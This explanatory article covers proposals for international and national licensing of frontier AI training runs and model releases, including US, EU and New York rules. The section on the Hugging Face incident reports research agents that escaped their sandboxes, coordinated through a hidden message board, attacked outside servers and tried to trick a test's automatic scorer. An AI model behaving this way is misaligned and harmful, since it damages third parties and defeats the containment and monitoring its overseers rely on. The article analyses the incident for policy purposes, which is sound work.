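# International licensing and pre-approval of frontier AI training runs and models

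## Frontier models, training runs and the idea of an international licence

International licensing of frontier AI is a proposal to require developers to get permission before they train or release one of the most capable AI models. An international body would either grant this licence itself or guarantee the standard by which countries grant it. The licensing authority could refuse or withdraw a licence. OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, suggested a similar international authority in May 2023, and scientists, political leaders and other AI companies have since put forward related ideas. As of early December 2026, no international body has such a power.

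A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set changes as developers release better ones. In the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), who came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, defined the term more narrowly, as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. They chose the word "could" because nobody can reliably predict which dangerous abilities a new model will have, and many of the precautions they recommended apply before anyone knows. They excluded narrow systems, such as a program that designs toxic molecules, because more targeted rules suit those better. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for use in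 law and suggested, as a first approximation, looking at models trained with more than some very large amount of computation.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The first stage of making one is pre-training. The developer feeds the network an enormous collection of text and computer code, split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each point the network predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Many trillions of these corrections produce a model with broad abilities, including some the developer did not aim for.

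Post-training is further training of the resulting model. The developer may show it examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, in which a program or a person scores the model's attempts at a task and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use post-training to make a model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and to improve its programming or mathematics. A post-training run can therefore make a model safer or more dangerous. The term "training run" covers both stages.

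Testing follows training and in practice overlaps with it. The developer's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, look for dangerous capabilities and check how far they can control the model. Anderljung and colleagues recommended that developers use the results to decide whether to release the model without restriction, release it with extra safeguards, or not release it. Meanwhile the developer may already be using the model internally to write software or do research towards its successor. At release, the last stage, the developer may give selected customers or the public access through a website or programming interface, or it may publish the model's parameters for download. A model with downloadable parameters is called an open-weight model, and its developer has no practical way to recall the copies.

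Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has made two decisions that affect different points in this sequence. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns. The company would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on the capabilities of later models. This waiting period is a response to the worry that models will soon build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The delay comes before the first stage and the waiting period comes between training and one kind of internal use, so neither concerns release, the only stage that the public sees.

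Few companies work at this level. Five US developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and the chip designer Nvidia signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to voluntary safety measures, as CNA reported in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The other large group is in China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI about six to seven months behind American AI, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American work closely. They do this partly by learning from the outputs of US models and adopting methods that US companies have already proved. These are one analyst's estimates, but on any similar estimate, an international licence for frontier models would mainly affect companies under two governments.

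### Measuring a training run

Most licensing proposals need a way to identify the largest training runs, and the usual measure is compute, the total amount of computing work in a run. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

For pre-training, a rule of thumb gives the total:

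C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Producing a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more. The rule ignores some smaller computations. Many recent models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and for those N is the number of active parameters.

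Pre-training a hypothetical model with 4×10^11 (400 billion) active parameters on 4×10^13 (40 trillion) tokens needs 6 × 4×10^11 × 4×10^13, or about 9.6×10^25 FLOP. If the developer has 50,000 chips that each sustain 4×10^14 FLOP/s, together they deliver 2×10^19 FLOP/s, and the run takes 4.8 million seconds, or about 56 days. Doubling the number of chips would shorten the run to 28 days but leave the number of FLOP unchanged, so a rule that counts FLOP would treat both runs alike.

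The rule appeals to regulators because a developer chooses N and D before training starts, so both sides can calculate the size of a run in advance, but they can measure the model's abilities only afterwards. The rule fits pre-training best. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate its attempts, which takes computation that the formula leaves out.

### The harms at issue

Advocates of licensing want to prevent misuse of the models, loss of human control over them, and races in which companies or countries cut corners to keep up. Anderljung and colleagues gave as examples of misuse helping a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, and carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks. They described loss of control as a model evading its overseers through deception. A group of Chinese and Western scientists named both dangers in a statement published in the Center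 for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, and added that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades".

The argument for making licences international rests on competition. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a July 2026 statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies. They argued that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. If they are right, a licence in one country would restrain its own developers but not those in rival countries. The signatories disagreed about the remedy, however. One Google employee called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred having a plan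 to panicking.

Experts also disagree about how likely the harms are. According to CNA, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, has argued that the security incidents of 2026 mostly reflect engineering failures and not an existential risk. Even where people agree about a capability, they may disagree about its effect. Anderljung and colleagues noted that a model which finds software flaws could help defenders more than attackers if the defenders find and repair the flaws first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold one back. This view implies that regulation could reduce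 the risk, but it provides no estimate of that risk to weigh against the cost of a licence.

### History of the proposal

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Congress that a new national agency should oversee AI and license the development of large-scale models, Quartz reported. A week later, on 22 May, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever extended the idea to international oversight in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even an AI that matches people in all areas. They expected the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities.

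The authority they proposed would cover any effort above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. They did not spell out a power to refuse a training run, but they wrote that developers below the threshold should be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", which suggests that they had licences in mind for those above it. They expected companies to adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily first, then individual countries to impose it, and the international agency to follow. They also suggested a collective limit on how much frontier capabilities may grow each year.

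In the post, OpenAI thought that stopping superintelligence altogether would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail. An authority that controls only the largest efforts has a smaller task, but it must also find the developers who do not apply. Later proposals inherited this tension. OpenAI's answer was that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way".

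Academic proposals followed in the same year. Anderljung and colleagues treated licensing as one option among several, alongside safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a supervisory authority with power to punish. They suggested that a government could license the deployment of frontier models and "potentially" their development. They argued for acting early because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a widely used model are hard to make reliable, and models can spread quickly beyond the reach of those safeguards. They warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly. Other scholars proposed jurisdictional certification, under which an international body would judge whether each country's AI regulation met an agreed standard and would leave the licensing of companies to national regulators.

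In an open letter in September 2024, scientists called for countries to set up AI authorities that would respond to incidents and cooperate with one another, and in the long term for a new international body that would prevent the development of dangerous models (Fortune, 2024). A year later, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called for a strongly enforced international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, but did not say what the lines should be. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* judged the call unlikely to change much in practice, largely because of American opposition. Some researchers drafted treaties in 2025, including one that would limit training and check that states complied.

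The calls of autumn 2026 came after AI agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment in July and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a machine-learning tools company. On 13 October about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter on models capable of cyberattacks; dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counts 463 signatories from 34 countries. They recommended that organisations keep such models on systems with no link to outside networks until there are safer ways to give them access. An international body would standardise these methods. Developers would have to report containment failures to this body, which would also keep a register that would eventually be made public.

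None of these recommendations includes a power to refuse a model. The body would write standards and collect reports, so it would resemble an accident investigator more than a licensing authority. Lowyat.NET reported in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) that the signatories described some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger procedures could have prevented. This supports enforceable containment rules more than it supports deciding in advance which models anyone may train.

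### The position in December 2026

No international body can refuse permission for a training run or a model release. The United Nations set up a scientific panel and a "global dialogue" on AI in 2025, but neither grants permissions. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution for frontier AI, but their statement was not binding and created no agency, as Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which draws on an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, does not endorse any particular regulatory approach.

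The most detailed recent requests are for national powers. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei urged the US Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of advanced systems for safety reasons, and to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to train successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) adds that he wants mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and government authority to block models that fail independent safety tests. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. US congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on superintelligence. Altman and Brockman, two of the three people who wrote the 2023 post, also argued on 30 November for "limits on how capable superintelligence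 becomes relative to people".

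## What a licence is and how it differs from notification, review and a ban

When the law requires a licence for an activity, nobody may carry it out until an authority has agreed. A drug company, for example, cannot sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it, and the regulator can later take the approval back. Four tests separate a licence from other forms of control:

- Permission comes before the activity.
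- The permission covers a named activity, such as training a particular model or releasing it to the public.
- The authority can refuse permission.
- The authority can withdraw permission later.

If a developer may go ahead as soon as it submits a form, the authority gains information but has no control over what happens next. If permission were not tied to a particular activity, a company could pass one inspection and then train any model it liked. If the authority could not refuse applications, every applicant could go ahead. The authority also needs the power to withdraw permission, because tests before release miss things. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, noted that even leading developers discover safety problems and new abilities in models they have already deployed.

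Writers on AI policy often use the word "licence" more loosely. Smith described a system in which developers "register with a government body" that then requires them to follow certain practices. This is licensing only if the body can refuse to register a developer. The table compares a licence with the instruments that people most often confuse with it.

| Instrument | Must the developer wait for consent? | Can the authority refuse? | What can happen later? |
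|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Yes | Yes | The authority can suspend or withdraw the licence |
| Notification | No | No | The authority can act only if another law lets it |
| Voluntary review | No | No | The reviewer can give advice |
| Certification | No, unless a law or a customer demands the certificate | The certifier can withhold the certificate, but the activity stays lawful | The certifier can withdraw the certificate |
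| Liability | No | No | A court can order the developer to pay for harm |
| Ban | Consent is not available | There is nothing to apply for | The authority can punish anyone who breaks the ban |

Small changes in a law can move a scheme from one row to another. Certification becomes a licence if the law forbids release without a certificate. Notification comes close to a licence if the developer must wait for a fixed period during which the authority may object, because the authority then gives permission by letting the period run out.

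### What a government can license

A government can license the developer, the data centre, the training run or the release. Smith, a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, showed how licences could work together across three stages of making a frontier model: acquiring the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft, which supplied the computing hardware for ChatGPT, would need a licence for its data centres. Its partner OpenAI would apply for a development licence to train a frontier model in one of those approved data centres, then for another licence to offer the trained model to customers. The regulator could attach conditions at every stage, such as protection against theft during training or tests for dangerous abilities before deployment.

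Smith also considered simpler versions. In one, a developer would obtain a single licence before it starts and keep it by meeting conditions throughout. In another, it would need a licence only for deployment, but the conditions would also cover how it trained the model. A deployment-only licence can come too late. If a developer trains a model in a data centre with poor security, a rival country may steal the model before the developer applies, and refusing the licence would not undo the theft.

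ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposed three tiers of licence for the United States in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A developer planning a training run above a set amount of compute would need a training licence, and would have to submit plans for reducing risks and for shutting down a system that proves too dangerous. A cloud provider or data centre above a set capacity would need a compute licence, and would have to keep track of its hardware and identify its customers. A company building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, and would have to declare the application's purpose and sector.

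ControlAI's first two tiers resemble Smith's, but its third is much broader. Smith's deployment licence covers the model, so the developer applies once. ControlAI would require a licence for each application built on a model, so thousands of companies could need one. ControlAI wants this tier to stop a developer from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for only one narrow use. To limit the burden, it proposes automatic approval for applications that closely resemble a licensed one and involve no significant increase in capability.

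Neither proposal makes clear how much a licence for the developer itself would add. ControlAI lists licensing developers among its regulator's tasks, but each of its three licences is for something the company does or operates. Withdrawing a general licence for the company would stop all of its projects at once. Such a licence could cover the company's security, finances and management, but it would provide little evidence about whether the next model is safe.

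ControlAI would combine its licences with outright prohibitions, which would apply even below the compute thresholds. Nobody could build an AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, or let AI systems improve or develop other AI systems. It would also forbid any system for which the developer cannot make a robust safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. This last prohibition is in effect a licence requirement, because an authority has to judge whether the safety case is good enough, just as it would judge an application. A true ban doesn't require this judgement, but it needs a definition of the forbidden thing that holds up in court, and "surpasses human intelligence" would be hard to define in that way.

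### Executive Order 14409

US policy in 2026 is harder to classify than these proposals. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, after Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models reach that level.

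The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer could ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with officials. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a draft from the previous month allowed 90 days, and that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory.

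As written, the order provides for voluntary review. Developers may decline to take part, and those that do take part need not wait for approval, because the 30-day limit applies to the government's access and does not lead to a decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concluded that the order stops short of formal licensing. It also identified possible gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, the criteria include too few models, or the review is too short to find the risks.

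Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. This prevents agencies from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but not from using a different law. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) therefore overstates the disclaimer's effect when it calls it an explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing.

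The agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, 2026) or by 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The order itself contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, 2026).

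### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to direct Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive covered even the company's own foreign employees and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials were worried about a reported way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

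Legally, the directive was a licence requirement. US export rules allow the Commerce Department to inform a single company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why these rules were an awkward fit for Fable 5. Under them, giving controlled "technology" or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives answers and never sees the model's parameters or code. The department had also decided earlier that "potential access" to a technology does not amount to releasing it, and had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

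The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If this lets outsiders copy a model's abilities, access begins to look like a transfer of technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on exports to foreigners inside the country exclude that version. The department also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, although the directive applied to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic, calling the legal authority "plausible", though he found the facts murky. A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

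The directive meets most of the four tests, but only for a narrow activity. From 12 June Anthropic needed permission to give foreigners access to two named models, and the department could refuse. Anthropic had not needed this permission when it released the models, and the requirement did not cover training or American users. In practice, the directive was therefore more like a product recall than approval before release. The global shutdown happened because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, which a company with better identity checks might have been able to do.

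### Does the United States now license frontier models?

Critics of the administration argue that these events created a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do. On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman wrote that the company had planned open access but changed the launch at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Conner argues that the request carried a threat because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic.

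*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the lists of partners that get early access to their cyber-capable models. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter, and the White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

Criticism has come from the right as well as from the administration's political opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials had acted after release and without a formal test or an agreed threshold.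 None of these critics opposes all government power over models. Conner accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, provided that Congress creates the power, the government discloses its decisions, and companies can challenge them in court.

An article in Just Security takes the opposing view, arguing that the June order creates no mandatory licensing, that the administration could not lawfully have imposed it without an existing or new statute, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the order as a voluntary and phased approach in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). The legal argument is sound for the order, but it does not settle the case of Fable 5, where the Commerce Department did invoke a statute. The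 lawsuit is about whether export law authorises what the department did.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. No US law requires a developer to obtain a licence before training a frontier model or releasing one to Americans. In practice, OpenAI delayed the general launch of GPT-5.6 for 12 days until officials agreed, and the Fable directive showed that the government was willing to interrupt access after a release. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of these releases in the summer of 2026. It describes national policy much less well, because the evidence covers only two companies and a few weeks, and nothing suggests that officials approved or refused a training run. If Congress gave the government the power to block models that fail independent safety tests, as Amodei requested in November, the licence would also exist in law.

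This difference matters for an international system because other countries could compare their own standards with a published American one, and an international body could check whether regulators applied it. Neither is possible when the benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished.

### Notification duties and the White House Accord

The European Union's AI Act relies on notification. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the Act's compute threshold for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The provider does not need permission to continue training or release the model, and does not have to wait for a reply. The Commission can act later, including by asking the provider to restrict or recall the model.

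Article 55 also requires providers of these models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes that duty as uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and it has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute suggests that doubt about which incidents the law covers may be part of the reason. A regulator in this position learns mainly about the incidents that developers decide they have to report.

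New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires more paperwork, some of it before release. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model (National Law Review, 2026). It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also register with the state, publish a safety framework and follow it, and regularly summarise the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

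Under this law, the state registers companies so that it knows whom to supervise. Registration resembles licensing, but the guide describes no power to refuse a model, and a developer can comply by filing its report on the day of release. The penalties give the state some influence over safety, because a developer that ignores its own published framework breaks the law. But developers write their own frameworks, so a company with modest commitments faces less risk of a penalty than one with strict commitments.

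The White House Accord of September 2026 is weaker still. Its six signatories promised four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists as internal safeguards during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and an independent committee of the company's board. The auditor resembles a certifier, but no government body has to consent, and a company that ignores a bad audit breaks a promise but no law. The one-page text suggests it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Trump described the arrangement as self-policing, which seems inconsistent with the approvals his officials reportedly gave over the summer.

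### Fusco's proposal

Federico Fusco, of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia, has proposed an option between these reporting duties and a licence. In a paper published on 16 November 2026, which Biometric Update summarises, he argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat from cyberattacks before anyone commits a crime or has an incident to report, so liability and incident reports come too late. He compared the United States, the EU and Saudi Arabia, and found that each is building some preventive rules, which differ in scope and legal force.

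Fusco's proposal would require the developer to notify a regulator confidentially, assess the risks and reduce them. It would then give different users different levels of access. The IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* explains the aim of this last step, which is to get powerful tools to people who defend computer systems while keeping the most dangerous abilities from those who might misuse them. For example, a hospital's security team might receive a model that finds software flaws, while the public receives a version that refuses to look for them. OpenAI and Anthropic already run programmes of this kind, but each company sets its own rules for whom to trust.

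The duties would apply only where a model has serious cyber capability and people could foreseeably be exposed to it. This would spare smaller developers and ordinary security researchers, whom a broad approval requirement could delay. Fusco wants the assessment to cover the model as the developer will deploy it, with its safeguards and tools, and wants the developer to revisit the assessment after an update or a safeguard failure. Outside evaluators would have to declare conflicts of interest and keep secret any findings that would help an attacker.

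This proposal could achieve much of what a licence would, and faster, for models released through a website or a programming interface. The developer can start with a few trusted users, widen access as defenders repair the flaws, and cut off anyone who misuses the model. The proposal is less convincing for open-weight models, because nobody can set different levels of access to a file that anyone can copy. It also depends on checking who the users are, which Anthropic could not do quickly enough in June. It focuses on cyberattacks after release, but several of the 2026 incidents happened while developers were still testing their models.

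Fusco describes his proposal as an alternative to licensing, but whether it is one depends on what happens when the regulator and the developer disagree. If the developer may release the model anyway, the regulator gets only advance warning and some time to prepare. If the regulator can insist on narrower access, the developer needs its consent for a wider release, and the proposal is then a licensing scheme for the most dangerous cyber-capable models.

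## Permission before training or permission before release

Anyone designing a licence for frontier models has to decide whether developers need it before training or only before release. If they need it only before release, they can train and test any model they like, and the authority judges a finished model. If they need it before training, the authority gains control much earlier but knows far less about what it is approving.

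In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues raised the possibility of licensing both the development and the deployment of models. To get a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that a new model met a set of safety standards before offering it widely. They thought this might not be enough for models that could cause large-scale harm, so they suggested adding a development licence, which could require a developer to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. They warned that licensing could be an excessive burden for the models of 2023, and favoured reserving it for the most dangerous activities, where weaker rules looked inadequate.

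### The argument for control before training

Supporters of requiring a licence before training argue that a model can do harm before its release and that someone can steal or leak it. They also argue that nobody can recall downloadable weights (the file of trained parameters), and that money already spent on training makes it harder to refuse permission later.

The claim about early harm rests on how developers work. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that a company tests a model on paid workers and uses it internally long before releasing it to the public, so development and deployment are hard to separate. A company might also never release a model and instead use it to invent things to sell, in which case a licence that covers only release would never apply.

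Theft matters because running a trained model costs far less than training one, so many more people could misuse a stolen model than could build their own. Anderljung and colleagues cited LLaMA, a model that Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted its weights on several websites. Because Meta had already shared the weights with outsiders, this leak is weaker evidence about theft from a developer's own computers. The risk of theft supports a narrower power than it first seems to, because although security has to be in place before the run starts, an authority can check a data centre without judging the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for a US approval system, would let the regulator certify data centres in advance according to the strongest attackers they could withstand.

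Model weights are hard to recall once people have downloaded them. That alone supports only a release licence, which would make it unlawful to publish weights without permission. But stolen weights are just as hard to recall, and they can be stolen before release, so the risk of theft is a reason for earlier control.

A training run that used 50,000 chips for 87 days, at $2 per chip per hour, would cost about $210 million in computing alone. If an authority refuses permission before the run, the developer can use the chips for something else. If it refuses afterwards, the developer has lost the money and may have investors and customers waiting, so it will fight harder. That pressure could influence the authority's decision, even though it doesn't affect how safe the model is. Anderljung and colleagues noted that some industries require approval during development, especially where projects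 need a lot of capital or involve dangerous objects. There is little direct evidence from AI. OpenAI stopped all training and use of one research model in July 2026, but it had never planned to sell that model.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face, caused mainly by that research model, is the best available test of whether a model can do serious harm before release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to May and June, when the company was using reinforcement learning to train several models it did not intend to release. Copies of the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, but they shared an internal service for installing software.

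In May, agents that could not complete their tasks began leaving notes for one another in this service. By 26 May, some had exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant it was. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a test of hacking ability, and the responders on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July.

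The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. On 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks rebuilt the message board and got back onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used exposed passwords and previously unknown software flaws to take over parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

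METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI was then bringing to market, and most of the rest to the research model.

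The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the earlier behaviour in training. They relied heavily on AI tools to read over a thousand very long transcripts, and described those tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators said nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

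Even so, the incident shows that a model can do serious harm before release. OpenAI would never have applied for a release licence for the research model. Release licensing can also leave a gap when a model is approved, as with GPT-5.6. US officials reportedly cleared it for a broad launch on 8 July, the day the agents regained internet access. They may have been right about the product, since OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for customers could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in this test. But the agents in July were running without those protections.

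A release licence could even make such incidents more likely. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with safeguards switched off to measure the models' full hacking ability and then design protections for release. An authority that demanded this kind of test but had no say in how the developer ran it would be encouraging a dangerous activity.

The incident is weaker evidence that an authority should be able to refuse a training run. The attack succeeded because the sandboxes had flaws, nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning, and staff did not act on early warnings. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though this is the company's own estimate, made afterwards. Binding rules on containment and monitoring would address the same failures without requiring anyone to decide whether the model should exist.

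### Objections to control before training

Before a run starts, nobody can say exactly what it will produce. Developers do have scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's average error from the size of the run. A simple version is:

L = E + k × C^(−α)

Here L is the average error in predicting the next token, C is the compute, and E is the error that would remain however large the run. The developer estimates E, k and α from smaller runs and uses them to calculate L for the large one. This helps the developer plan, but a regulator can't determine from the average error whether the model can, for example, break into a bank's computer systems.

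Anderljung and colleagues reported that average error tends to fall smoothly as runs grow, while particular abilities can improve suddenly. Their examples included unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Simple arithmetic shows one way this can happen. Suppose a hacking task has 20 steps and the model must get every step right:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
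|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model can improve gradually at each step of a 20-step break-in, yet jump from almost always failing at the whole task to usually succeeding. Sceptics argue that some apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the question was disputed. But an attacker who completes only 19 of the 20 steps has not broken in, so the jump still poses a practical difficulty for regulators.

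This objection rules out any licence that depends on knowing a model's abilities in advance, but an authority can still base a licence on the developer's preparations. Before the run, it can check whether the data centre is secure, whether the test environment is isolated and who has the power to stop the work. Uncertainty about the model makes these checks more valuable.

A related objection is that most training runs are harmless, so a general duty to ask permission would delay many useful models to stop a few dangerous ones. Nobody has good figures for the share of runs that are dangerous. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, so OpenAI's problems were not unique, but calculating a rate would also require the number of uneventful runs. In a survey of 51 experts cited by Anderljung and colleagues, 94% agreed that leading AI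 companies should assess risks before training, and 93% that they should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey covered what companies should do, not government licences, but its results are more consistent with a system that lets most runs begin and stops the ones that go wrong than with one that refuses many at the outset.

Controls on training also affect research, because scientists train models to learn how they work and how to make them safer. Anderljung and colleagues worried that by burdening this work, regulation could worsen the danger it was meant to reduce. OpenAI's response to the July 2026 incident supports their concern. It included new training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken, and smaller runs to check the models' behaviour before its largest planned run. A slow licensing authority could have delayed both.

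Governments already license some research. Anderljung and colleagues gave two US examples. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate and fly under restrictions, and most people who work with certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections. The government can list these germs and toxins because it knows which are dangerous, whereas with AI it would be licensing research whose danger is often unknown until the work is well under way.

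### Staged permission

A compromise is to give permission in stages. The authority would set hold points, a term from engineering inspection for moments when work must stop until an inspector agrees it can continue. The authority can concentrate on the developer's preparations at an early hold point and on what the model can do at later ones.

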